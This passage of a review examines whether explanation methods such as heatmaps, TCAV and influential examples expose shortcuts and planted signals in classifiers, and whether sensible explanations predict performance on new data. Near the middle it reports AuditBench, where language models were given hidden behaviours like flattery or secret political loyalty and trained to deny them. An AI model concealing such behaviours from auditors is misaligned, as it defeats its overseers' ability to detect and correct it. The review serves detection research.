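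A network does not always learn a signal that someone plants, so they measured each network's reliance on it with a spurious score,

$$\text{score} = P\bigl(f(x + c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr),$$

where $x + c$ is the image $x$ with signal $c$ added and $j$ is the class that had the signal in training. Suppose a network assigns 200 untagged X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag moves 180 of them to "pre-puberty". The score is then 0.9. The researchers counted a network as defective if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

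They then used three measures, each of which answers a practical question:

- **Known signal:** if the defective network sees a tagged image, does its heatmap mark the tag and nothing else? A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern:** if no image has a tag, do the heatmaps of the defective network look like those of the sound one? A high score is bad, because someone who never sees a tagged image would get no warning.
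- **False alarm:** if the image has a tag, do the heatmaps of the sound network look like those of the defective one? A high score is bad, because the sound network would come under suspicion too. A variant compares the sound network's heatmap with a picture that marks only the tag.

The table gives the scores for the hospital tag, again as structural similarity.

| Measure | Hands, gradient | Hands, guided backpropagation | Dogs, gradient | Dogs, guided backpropagation |
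| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| False alarm, compared with the tag itself | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The defective networks' heatmaps marked the tag, but so did the sound networks' heatmaps. On the dog pictures, the sound network's gradient heatmap matched the tag slightly better (0.76) than the defective network's did (0.71), so for those pictures a heatmap that marks the tag is no evidence that the network relies on it.

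Guided backpropagation was the best method at detecting known signals and the worst at avoiding false alarms. The 2020 experiment suggests why. A method that hardly depends on the network's upper layers probably marks any sharp edge in the image, including the letters of a tag, whatever the network has learned.

Some false alarms may reflect a real but small effect. When the spurious score is below 0.1, the tag rarely changes the answer, but it may still influence the output. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) reports a similar case, in which researchers added coughs to speech recordings so that an emotion classifier would learn to rely on them. Explanations located the coughs well, with an average AUROC of 0.92. For one recording, the explanation of a classifier trained on clean data also gave the cough some weight, probably because the training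 data contained few coughs and the unusual sound affected the classifier's output. Such an attribution can be faithful and still mislead someone who reads it as a sign of a shortcut.

The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that heatmaps give no warning when the signal is unknown. The scores support this for guided backpropagation. The other methods' scores are between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the two networks' heatmaps did look different. But two sound networks with different starting weights may also have different heatmaps, and a developer with one network has nothing to compare it with.

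The explanations failed most clearly on the blurred background. Even when the researchers knew about the blur, the known-signal scores were only 0.13 to 0.35, because a heatmap can't clearly show that part of the image is out of focus.

### Concepts and influential examples

The same study tested two other kinds of explanation. The first, called TCAV, measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user chooses:

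1. Collect images that show the concept, such as X-rays with a hospital tag, and images that don't.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups by the network's internal activations. Its weights define a direction that stands for the concept.
3. Measure whether moving the activations in that direction raises the score of the class.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than heatmaps. It did not detect the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist or the finger joints, the results for defective and sound networks were too similar to reveal the tag. A tool that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments might help, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried.

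The second kind of explanation lists the training examples with the most influence on a prediction. For a tagged X-ray, a defective network's list contained more tagged examples, which could alert an inspector who picked a tagged X-ray and noticed the tags. A common quality measure for such lists is the share of examples that belong to the correct class. This share was higher for defective networks because all the tagged training images belong to one class, so an inspector who relied on the measure would have trusted those networks more.

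### Informed and uninformed inspectors

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier. They told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings on the same 1-to-5 scale.

| Shown with the predictions | Not told, sound model | Not told, defective model | Told, sound model | Told, defective model |
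| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

People who had not been told about the defect never conclusively rejected a defective model. Heatmaps and concept scores lowered their median rating from 4 to 3, but a 3 means "undecided", and a model with that rating might well go into use. Among those who had been told, only the group with concept scores rejected the defective model. Their explanation listed "hospital tag" as an item with a score, while the other groups had to spot the tag in a picture.

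Ratings of this kind also depend on both whether people noticed the defect and whether they thought it mattered. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) found that people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some people who gave a 3 or 4 may therefore have noticed the defect.

### Information that people cannot see

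In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object to the three measures and to part of the conclusion. They built artificial heatmaps, some perfect and some pure noise, and computed the measures on both. The known-signal score was 1.00 for the perfect heatmaps and 0.97 for the noise, so a high score can be meaningless. The 2022 paper they criticize had found a similarity near 0 for random images, so the scale evidently depends on the images and how the noise is added. The measures also use different units for heatmaps, concepts and training examples, so they can't show which kind of explanation is best.

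The proposed alternative replaces the human inspector with a classifier:

1. For each planted signal, train 100 defective and 100 sound networks with different starting weights.
2. Compute explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and train a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network produced it.
3. Test the classifier on new images and the remaining 30 networks of each kind. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and 0.5 is chance.

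The idea comes from information theory. An ideal classifier's average loss in bits would be $1 - D_{\text{JS}}$, where $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. The divergence is 0 if the sets have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers fell short of the ideal, so the researchers report accuracy instead.

The researchers tested the method on two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes. The planted signals were a small square in a corner, a stripe, and faint noise over the whole image.

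| Explanation | Flat shapes: square | Flat shapes: stripe | Flat shapes: noise | 3D shapes: square | 3D shapes: stripe | 3D shapes: noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heatmap (integrated gradients) | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Influential training examples | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

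All the scores are above chance, even for noise, which has no location that a heatmap could mark. On the 3D shapes, the classifier recognised defective networks almost perfectly from heatmaps in which a person sees nothing suspicious. The images used for those heatmaps did not contain the signal and belonged to unrelated classes.

Cardozo and colleagues' finding that explanations contain traces of a defect is compatible with the user studies, in which people mostly failed to find such traces. Their classifier had learned from 140 networks what this particular signal does to an explanation, whereas a developer who suspects nothing has no such examples. A harder test would train the classifier on networks that rely on squares or stripes and check whether it recognised networks that rely on noise.

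Better methods for this would be useful, because defects that people can't see also occur outside laboratory tests. According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), medical images contain subtle traces of a patient's sex, age or race that networks can use as shortcuts.

Some traces of the defect are visible even in explanations of images without the signal, though. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that learned to recognise cars by a white square added to one corner. It scored 98% on marked images but 63% on clean ones. On marked images, the heatmap peaked in that corner 96% of the time with a gradient method and 100% of the time with Grad-CAM, which draws coarser heatmaps from a network's internal feature maps. On clean images, it still peaked there 56% and 92% of the time. A person who saw many heatmaps peak in the same empty corner would probably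 get suspicious without knowing about the square.

### Explanations compared with predictions alone

If people can find a defect just by looking at predictions, an explanation adds little. Sixt and colleagues tested this with 240 people and pictures of two imaginary animal species made of blocks. The species differ in leg position, but the researchers had also linked the animals' colour and the blocks' shape to the species. Participants had to say which attributes the network used.

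One group saw 50 pictures arranged in columns by the network's output, with no explanation. A second group saw concepts that a program had extracted from the network, and did worse than the first. A third saw counterfactuals, which are pictures altered step by step until the network's output changes. This group did about as well as the first overall, but identified some attributes more accurately.

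Heatmaps have done better than this in some settings. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) showed 1,150 participants a classifier's predictions for a series of pictures. Each participant saw the predictions with only one type of heatmap or none, and then had to predict the classifier's answers on new pictures without heatmaps. The table shows the share of correct predictions in the last of three sessions.

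| Heatmaps during practice | Wolf or husky, judged by background | Species of leaf | ImageNet pictures, half of them misclassified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Heatmaps helped participants a lot with the biased wolf classifier, whose rule they had to work out for themselves. This is the best evidence against the view that people need to know the defect in advance. But the rule was simple and the background was easy to see. On ImageNet, where a strong model made mistakes for many different reasons, no heatmap method helped over the three sessions. Standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which methods would help people.

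More recent user studies often don't ask people to find a defect. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether heatmaps gave enough information and made them trust the prediction. An explanation that made people trust a defective model would score well on trust. In one study for *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people how closely generated pictures resembled what a heatmap marked.

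### Automated inspectors

A program can form and test far more hypotheses than a person who looks at heatmaps. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, gave this job to a language model that can run experiments on an image classifier:

1. Look at the pictures with the highest scores for a class, such as "vase", and guess what the classifier relies on.
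2. Generate or edit pictures to test the guess, for example by removing the flowers from a vase.
3. When a guess seems right, generate new pictures with and without the suspected attribute, and check whether the scores separate as expected.
4. If they do not, revise the guess and start again, for up to ten rounds.

The researchers tested the agent on 130 models with planted preferences, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores to birds away from a beach. The agent's descriptions predicted the models' scores better than descriptions from an agent that skipped the third and fourth steps. They were less accurate for preferences that run against stereotypes, such as an apron detector that favours men, perhaps because the language model does not readily suggest them.

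The agent can also miss a second cue once it has found the first. It found both attributes in 80% of cases when a model required them together, but in only 20% when either was enough, probably because it stopped after the first. The test included only five models of each type, and the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, so a current language model might do better.

For text, *UNMASK* (2026) screens possible cues without attribution. Suppose "masterpiece" is associated with positive film reviews. The method takes the negative reviews that contain the word and measures how often the classifier labels them positive. If this happens in 30% of them but in only 10% of negative reviews without the word, the classifier probably relies on it. Only cues that pass a significance test go on to more demanding experiments with rewritten text. The screening needs examples whose label contradicts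 the cue, so it would not work on the bird and dog data, where every bird was in front of a sky.

In *AuditBench*, the largest test of this kind on language models, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in 56 models. They trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour.

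| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from a separate auditing program | 30.9% |
| Many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or change a model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% for one group of models but made almost no difference for others. As in the study with the block animals, looking at many outputs worked better than most explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that current tools of this type have not clearly helped such agents.

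Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence of a behaviour in a separate test without helping the agent. The agent sometimes used the tool too little, could not tell signal from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. The quality testers who saw a heatmap on the wrong part of a dog picture and recommended the model anyway had a similar problem.

Planted defects may also differ from natural ones. In *AuditBench*, the agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) considers it unclear whether results on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. The signals planted in image classifiers were extremely strong, since a spurious score above 0.85 means the tag almost always decides the answer. The aeroplane classifier that used the padding at the border still relied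 mostly on the aeroplane, and a defect that small is probably harder to find than any of the tags.

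## Does a sensible explanation mean the model will do well on the test data?

A suspicious explanation can be good evidence that a model is unfit for new data. The opposite inference, from a sensible explanation to a fit model, needs more support. Suppose a hospital wants to use a pneumonia classifier trained elsewhere, and every heatmap its staff inspect marks the lungs. To conclude that the classifier will do well there, they need four premises:

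1. The explanations are faithful, so the classifier really does rely on the lungs.
2. The inspected X-rays resemble the ones the classifier will receive, so no other rule takes over in use.
3. The same appearance of the lungs means the same diagnosis at this hospital.
4. The classifier draws the right conclusion from what the lungs look like.

It takes less to show that a model will do badly than to show that it will do well, because one bad feature can be enough to ruin its predictions, and having a good feature doesn't guarantee accurate ones. The first premise is open to doubt because explanations can be unfaithful and defective models can produce normal-looking heatmaps. But the other three premises can each fail even when the explanation is perfectly faithful.

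### When a feature changes its meaning

The third premise fails under concept shift. Suppose the toy model $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ matched the correct answer in training. In the new data, the correct answer becomes $x_1 + 2x_2$, but the inputs come from the same distribution as before, with averages of 2 and 1.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Shapley values | Prediction | Correct answer in training | Correct answer in new data |
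| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 5) | 2 and 4 | 11 | 11 | 13 |
| (4, 0) | 4 and −1 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| (0, 3) | −4 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The inputs, the explanations and the predictions have the same distributions as in training, because neither the model nor the source of the inputs has changed. Only the last column is new. The error on each input is now $x_1 - x_2$. If both features have a variance of 1 and are independent, the mean squared error rises from 0 to 3. (Always guessing the new average would give 5.)

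Mougan and colleagues give this example with arbitrary coefficients to show that their explanation shift detector can't detect such a change. They also give an example that uses labels, fitting one model to the target $x_1^2 x_2$ and another to $x_1 x_2^2$, with the same inputs. The two targets had the same distribution, and so did the two models' predictions, but the Shapley values differed. A developer with labels could measure the error directly, but fitting a second model and comparing explanations would also show which features now related differently to the target.

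### What unlabelled data leave open

The toy case is an example of a general result by Garg and colleagues that unlabelled inputs alone are not enough to determine accuracy on new data. They proved that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if the training distribution, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine $P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label for each new input. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new data.

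An attribution depends only on the model and on unlabelled inputs, so no explanation method, however good, can supply the missing information.

With an assumption, the problem can become easy. Under covariate shift, a developer can reweight the errors on held-out examples:

$$\text{error}_{\text{test}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[f(x) \neq y]\right].$$

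Suppose a vision model gets 5% of daytime pictures and 30% of night pictures wrong, and 10% of the training pictures show night scenes. Its held-out error is 7.5%. If half of the new pictures show night scenes, the formula gives an error of 17.5%. The formula only works if every kind of new input also occurs in the training data. If only the frequencies of the classes have changed, the weights have to be $p_{\text{test}}(y)/p_{\text{train}}(y)$ instead, and we can't tell from the unlabelled data which case applies.

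*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises earlier performance estimators for taking all their evidence from the model under evaluation, whose predictions may be biased on the new data. Its method adds guidance from a foundation model that works well across many sources. This brings in new information, but the developer then has to assume that the foundation model is reliable on the new data.

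Li and colleagues proved a theorem that connects explanations with accuracy on unseen examples. With high probability, a model's expected squared error is at most four times its training error, plus a term for how badly simple local explanations fit the model, plus a term for how complex those explanations are taken together. So a model that simple explanations can approximate well has a better guarantee. But the theorem assumes that the unseen examples come from the training distribution. The guarantee also doesn't depend on whether the explanations are sensible, and a simple explanation that lists only a patient's identification number could fit the model perfectly.

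### The right feature, used wrongly

A model can rely on the right feature and still have learned the wrong relation. Suppose the correct answer is $x^2$, and in training $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best-fitting straight line is $x - \tfrac{1}{6}$, which is never off by more than $\tfrac{1}{6}$ on that range. At $x = 3$ the correct answer is 9, but the line gives 2.83. The Shapley value of $x$ there is 2.5, and any irrelevant features get 0. The explanation attributes the prediction to the one feature that matters, even if the developer explains the test inputs themselves.

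The inputs in this failure are far outside the training range, but *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that a model can also fail on inputs in the middle of the training data. In one example, 1,000 training points and 1,000 test points alternate along a line. All the training points have label 0 and all the test points have label 1. The classifier has to separate the labels with a single cut-off.

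- The relation between position and label never changes, so this is covariate shift.
- The two sets of inputs are almost indistinguishable. On any stretch of the line, the shares of training and test points differ by at most 0.1 percentage points.
- Some cut-off is perfect for the training points, and another is perfect for the test points.

Yet a classifier that fits the training points predicts 0 almost everywhere and gets nearly every test point wrong. An explanation of its predictions could only show that it used the position, which does determine the label.

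The example lacks a single cut-off that works for both sets. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift isn't enough for successful learning unless the inputs are similar and one classifier of the chosen type does well on both distributions. This applies to every learning algorithm without test labels. Reweighting the training examples to match the test inputs isn't a safe remedy either. Ben-David and colleagues describe pairs of tasks that look the same from the available data, but reweighting helps a lot in one and does great harm in the other.

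Real labels don't alternate like this, so the example is a worst case. But two X-rays are practically never identical, so a developer can infer little about a new X-ray from the assumption that identical inputs have the same label. The developer also has to assume that similar X-rays have similar diagnoses, and that the classifier's measure of similarity is sensible.

### Training a model to look in the right place

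If sensible explanations and good performance on new data went together, training a model to rely on the right region of an image should improve both. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this on chest X-rays in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They say they initially believed that heatmaps could reveal poor generalization.

In the first task, a network had to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one collection and 90% of the healthy ones from the other. In the test data, this was reversed. The right region was a circle that left out the edges of the image, where the collections differ. The second task was to detect pneumonia, which was linked in the same way to the direction from which the X-ray was taken. Here the right region was the boxes experts had drawn around signs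 of disease.

The researchers compared ordinary training with five methods that use these regions:

- **Masked** trains on images in which the pixels outside the region are shuffled.
- **ActDiff** trains on full images, but penalises the network if its internal representation differs from the one for the shuffled version.
- **Adversarial** has the same aim, but uses a second network that tries to tell the two representations apart.
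- **GradMask** and **RRR** penalise large gradients outside the region.

To score a heatmap, they selected its strongest pixels, as many as the region contains, and divided the area shared by the selection and the region by the total area they cover together. A perfect match scores 1. The table gives this score for integrated gradients and the AUROC on the test data, averaged over ten networks.

| Training method | Heart: AUROC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: overlap |
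| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary, no misleading correlation | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

On the heart task, ActDiff moved the heatmaps much closer to the right region, but the AUROC rose only from 0.70 to 0.73. Ordinary training on data without the misleading correlation reached 0.93, even though its heatmaps overlapped less with the right region. On pneumonia, GradMask had the best overlap by a simpler gradient measure (0.17, up from 0.10), but its AUROC was no better than chance. The model had apparently stopped relying on the viewing direction without learning to recognise the disease.

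Heatmaps were strongly related to accuracy only on artificial images, where the network had to count crosses and the only misleading cue was a small box in one corner that gave away the answer. A difference between two hospitals or two viewing directions, by contrast, can affect the whole image, including the lungs. Viviano and colleagues point out that none of their methods removes a misleading cue inside the right region. A heatmap that marks the lungs would look the same whether the network used signs of disease or the contrast of the picture.

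Some caution is needed with the pneumonia figures because all the overlaps are tiny. If the boxes covered a tenth of the image, randomly chosen pixels would score about 0.05. All the heatmaps being compared are poor, so the comparison gives little evidence about what a really good heatmap would mean. The researchers also mention that they used small samples and strong shifts.

In the main experiments, the researchers tuned each method on validation data with the same reversed correlation as the test data, which a developer without labels from the new source could not do. When they used validation data that matched the training data instead, and did not tune the strength of the penalties, the gains on pneumonia almost disappeared. Ordinary training had a test AUROC of 0.37, and the best method, Masked, reached 0.43. On the heart task, Masked still raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.78.

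### A flaw that no inspected input triggers

The second premise fails if the model has a rule that none of the inspected inputs triggers. In the switch example, a developer could find the rare rule by inspecting enough training inputs. But many developers now start from a model that someone else trained, and they can't see its training data.

*Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) studies this situation. In its illustration, a company trains a horse classifier on pictures with a copyright tag, but the user has only pictures without the tag. The classifier labels all of the user's pictures correctly, and every heatmap marks the horse. The heatmaps are accurate, because the classifier does rely on the horse in these pictures. Once in use, the classifier labels a picture of a cat with a copyright tag as a horse.

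Since the user can't find the flaw, Linhardt and colleagues propose weakening everything in the network that the approved examples don't use. They look for new weights that keep the explanations of the approved examples close to the original ones and otherwise make the network respond as little as possible to its neurons. With some simplifications, the solution is to multiply the activation of each neuron $i$ by

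$$c_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2] + \lambda},$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, the average runs over the approved examples, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pruning. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a horse neuron with a mean squared activation of 4 keeps 98% of its effect. A tag neuron that is never active on the approved examples loses all of it. A neuron that is rarely active, with a mean of 0.05, keeps a third.

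A single neuron often responds to both horses and tags, so a second version, PCA-EGEM, applies the same formula to combinations of neurons. It finds the combinations that vary most on the approved examples and shrinks the others.

The clearest result is for text. The researchers added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion." to a quarter of the positive film reviews in the training data, and trained a language model to classify reviews as positive or negative. They then pruned the model using 2,000 ordinary reviews.

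| Model | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | Accuracy with the sentence added to every review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 92.4% | 50.0% |
| Pruned | 90.1% | 88.8% |

The original model does no better than guessing, and the ordinary reviews would not have revealed this. The flaw seems to depend on how the model happens to split words. It splits "unrefined" into pieces, one of which is "fine", and without that word the model didn't learn the shortcut.

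Results on images were more mixed. For handwritten digits with a small mark in the corner, adding the mark to every image reduced the original network's accuracy by about 30%, and pruning restored almost all of the loss. For pictures of skin lesions, where coloured patches were the misleading cue, only PCA-EGEM improved accuracy on images with patches by more than ten percentage points, and it didn't remove the effect completely. Further training on a small number of clean lesion pictures barely helped, so leaving a cue out of a little new training data evidently isn't enough to make a network unlearn it.

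Pruning can make a model less accurate on clean data. Linhardt and colleagues chose the strongest pruning that lowered accuracy on held-out clean examples by at most 5%, and they recommend a limit between 1% and 5%. Users can't measure the benefit until the hidden cue appears, so they can't check beforehand whether it justifies the lost accuracy. Pruning wasn't worthwhile for a network that told mountain bikes from tandems and relied slightly on a grey frame around the picture, because no method improved its accuracy on framed pictures.

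The method also doesn't distinguish bad unused rules from good ones. If the switch is off in every approved example, pruning would remove the model's use of $x_2$, even if its predictions should depend on $x_2$ when the switch is on. Pruning also keeps any flaw that the approved examples activate. The explanations only help the user decide which examples to approve, since the formula uses only activations. The method therefore requires approved examples that represent the test data well, which is the premise it was meant to do without.

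### What an exact attribution leaves open

As earlier examples showed, raising a feature with a positive Shapley value can lower the output, and a feature with a score of zero can still matter. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general limit that holds even for exact attributions.

If a model has a single feature $x$, spread evenly between −1 and 1, then the Shapley value of $x$ for an input with $x = 0.5$ is the model's output for that input minus its average output over that range.

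| Model | Output at 0.5 | Average output | Shapley value | Effect of raising $x$ slightly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2x$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | output rises |
| $4x$ below 0, and 0 above | 0 | −1 | 1 | none |
| $6x$ below 0, and $-2x$ above | −1 | −2 | 1 | output falls |

All three models have the same attribution because the average depends on their behavior far from the input. Integrated gradients gives the same scores if its reference inputs come from the same distribution.

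The theorem covers any attribution method with two properties. It must be complete, which means that the scores add up to the output minus the average output on the reference inputs. It must also be linear, which means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. There are two further conditions:

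- Some of the reference inputs have values of the feature outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The model could be any function that behaves in the specified way inside the neighbourhood and consists of a few linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

Now choose any two ways in which the output might depend on the feature near the input, such as "rises" and "stays flat". Someone looks at the attribution and decides which of the two is true, possibly with the help of a coin. Let the sensitivity be their lowest chance of being right among all models of the first kind, and the specificity their lowest chance among all models of the second kind. Then

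$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss that ignores the attribution achieves 0.5 for both, so in the worst case the attribution doesn't help. This applies directly to whether a model is sensitive to a watermark.

A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For very simple curves of the form $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, the attribution at $x = 1$ had the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the curves. They also trained networks on five tables and three image collections, and tested how well attributions predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.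 The image tests probably understate what heatmaps can show, because they treated single pixels as features, while a person reading a heatmap looks at whole regions.

Some questions do have reliable answers. If the model is linear, all the usual methods recover its behaviour. For questions about very small changes, the gradient is enough for any model that has one. For larger changes, a developer can query the model by changing a feature repeatedly and watching the output. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the developer wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The researchers' formula shows that five random queries detect a sensitive model 92% of the time and never raise a false alarm. Testing ten features together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, takes roughly 20,000 queries, because the number of queries grows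 exponentially with the number of features.

A developer who already suspects a particular feature needs far fewer queries. Lapuschkin and colleagues queried their model directly when they pasted the source tag onto a picture of a car, as did DeGrave and colleagues when they swapped the markers on two X-rays. The theorem doesn't weaken their conclusions, because those rest on the edits and not on the heatmaps that suggested the edits. But a query only shows what the model does, and whether that is right for the new data depends on the labels.

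### Odd explanations from models that generalise

The opposite mistake is to reject a good model because its explanations look wrong. Choosing among networks by their heatmaps would have led to this mistake in the pneumonia experiment by Viviano and colleagues. ActDiff raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68, the best result of any method, but the overlap between the heatmaps and the expert boxes fell from 0.05 to 0.02. The overlap also fell with two other ways of computing the heatmaps.

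The artificial images are a cleaner case because the Masked network never saw the telltale box during training, so it can't have learned to use it as a shortcut. The network generalised, but its heatmaps still marked the box. Viviano and colleagues suggest that a network may learn to detect certain shapes inside the right region and then respond to similar shapes elsewhere. For example, the box and the crosses may have similar edges. Such a response can be too weak, or too similar for both classes, to change many answers.

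An odd feature can also be useful. Linhardt and colleagues pruned a classifier that recognises blond hair in portraits, using examples where the heatmap marked the hair. The original classifier had treated shirt collars as evidence against blond hair. The pruned version relied on collars much less and recognised more of the blond men and more of the blond people wearing neckties. But it recognised fewer of the blond people in blurry pictures and fewer of those wearing hats. When the hair is hard to see, a classifier has only weaker clues from the rest of the picture, and a heatmap that marks those clues would look wrong to someone who expects it to mark hair.

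## Are explanations accurate on unfamiliar inputs?

Explanations may be inaccurate for inputs from the new source, which are the inputs a developer checking coverage most needs explained. Many methods query the model on altered inputs that never occur in use, so their explanations partly describe how the model behaves on those inputs. A method may also work well for one population of inputs and badly for another.

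### Queries on inputs that never occur

LIME and the usual approximations of Shapley values remove features from an input and measure how the output changes. Two models that agree on every real input can behave differently on these altered copies. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in all real data and have mean 0, and removing a feature means setting it to 0.

| Model | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) | Shapley values for (1, 1) |
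| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| $11x_1 - 10x_2$ | 1 | 11 | −10 | 11 and −10 |

The explanations differ only because of the two copies in the middle columns, which never occur. The second model's large scores are a useful warning if the new source contains inputs like (1, 0), but a false alarm if the features are equal there too.

Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, measured how unusual LIME's altered copies are. For each of 717 test posts about Christianity and atheism from the original LIME experiments, they compared the copies with the most similar training posts. With 20 copies per post, a statistical test found a difference between the two groups for every post. The classifier's outputs on the two groups also differed for 72% of the posts, and for all of them with 200 copies. LIME's linear models matched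 the classifier poorly, and the match was even worse on photographs.

The first result is unsurprising, since a post with half its words missing differs from a complete one. The outputs should also differ somewhat, because LIME removes words to see how the output changes. The study therefore shows that LIME relies on unusual inputs, but not how often this makes its explanations wrong. A larger difference was associated with a worse fit only in some cases.

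### Masked scans that look healthy

Medical images provide a clearer case of harm. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a network that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out parts of the scan unrelated to the tumour, the network's answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, masking pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when it left visible the central areas most likely to contain a tumour. An attribution method that masks patches would then attribute the diagnosis to irrelevant patches.

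This distortion is called missingness bias. To measure it, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the model predicts each class on masked and on complete inputs:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

where $p_c$ is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of masked inputs. If the model calls half the complete scans healthy but 80% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.19.

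Their correction, MCal, leaves the model as it is and adjusts its raw class scores $z$ to $Wz + b$. They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the adjusted prediction for a masked input matches the model's original prediction for the complete input. With four classes, fitting the 20 numbers in $W$ and $b$ takes seconds. They recommend a separate correction for each level of masking.

On one of the three collections of medical images, the correction lowered the bias from 0.170 to 0.009, while filling the masked patches with the average colour lowered it only to 0.097. On one of the medical tables, the correction lowered the bias from 0.102 to 0.00002. Retraining the model on masked inputs did best on the brain scans, with a bias of 0.0007, and usually did better than a single correction applied at all levels of masking.

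The measure can miss bias because it only compares class frequencies. If masking changed as many predictions from healthy to tumour as from tumour to healthy, the measured bias would be 0. But explanations also improved on a separate test, which keeps only the highest-scoring patches and checks whether the model remains confident. In selected examples, LIME gave less weight to patches at the border after the correction. A developer checking coverage could easily mistake a heatmap that marks the border for evidence of a shortcut.

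### Training the model on incomplete inputs

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain why unusual inputs are a problem. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and the model has learned nothing about kinds of input it never saw. Its output on those inputs is still a fact about the model, but it depends on accidents such as the model's random starting weights.

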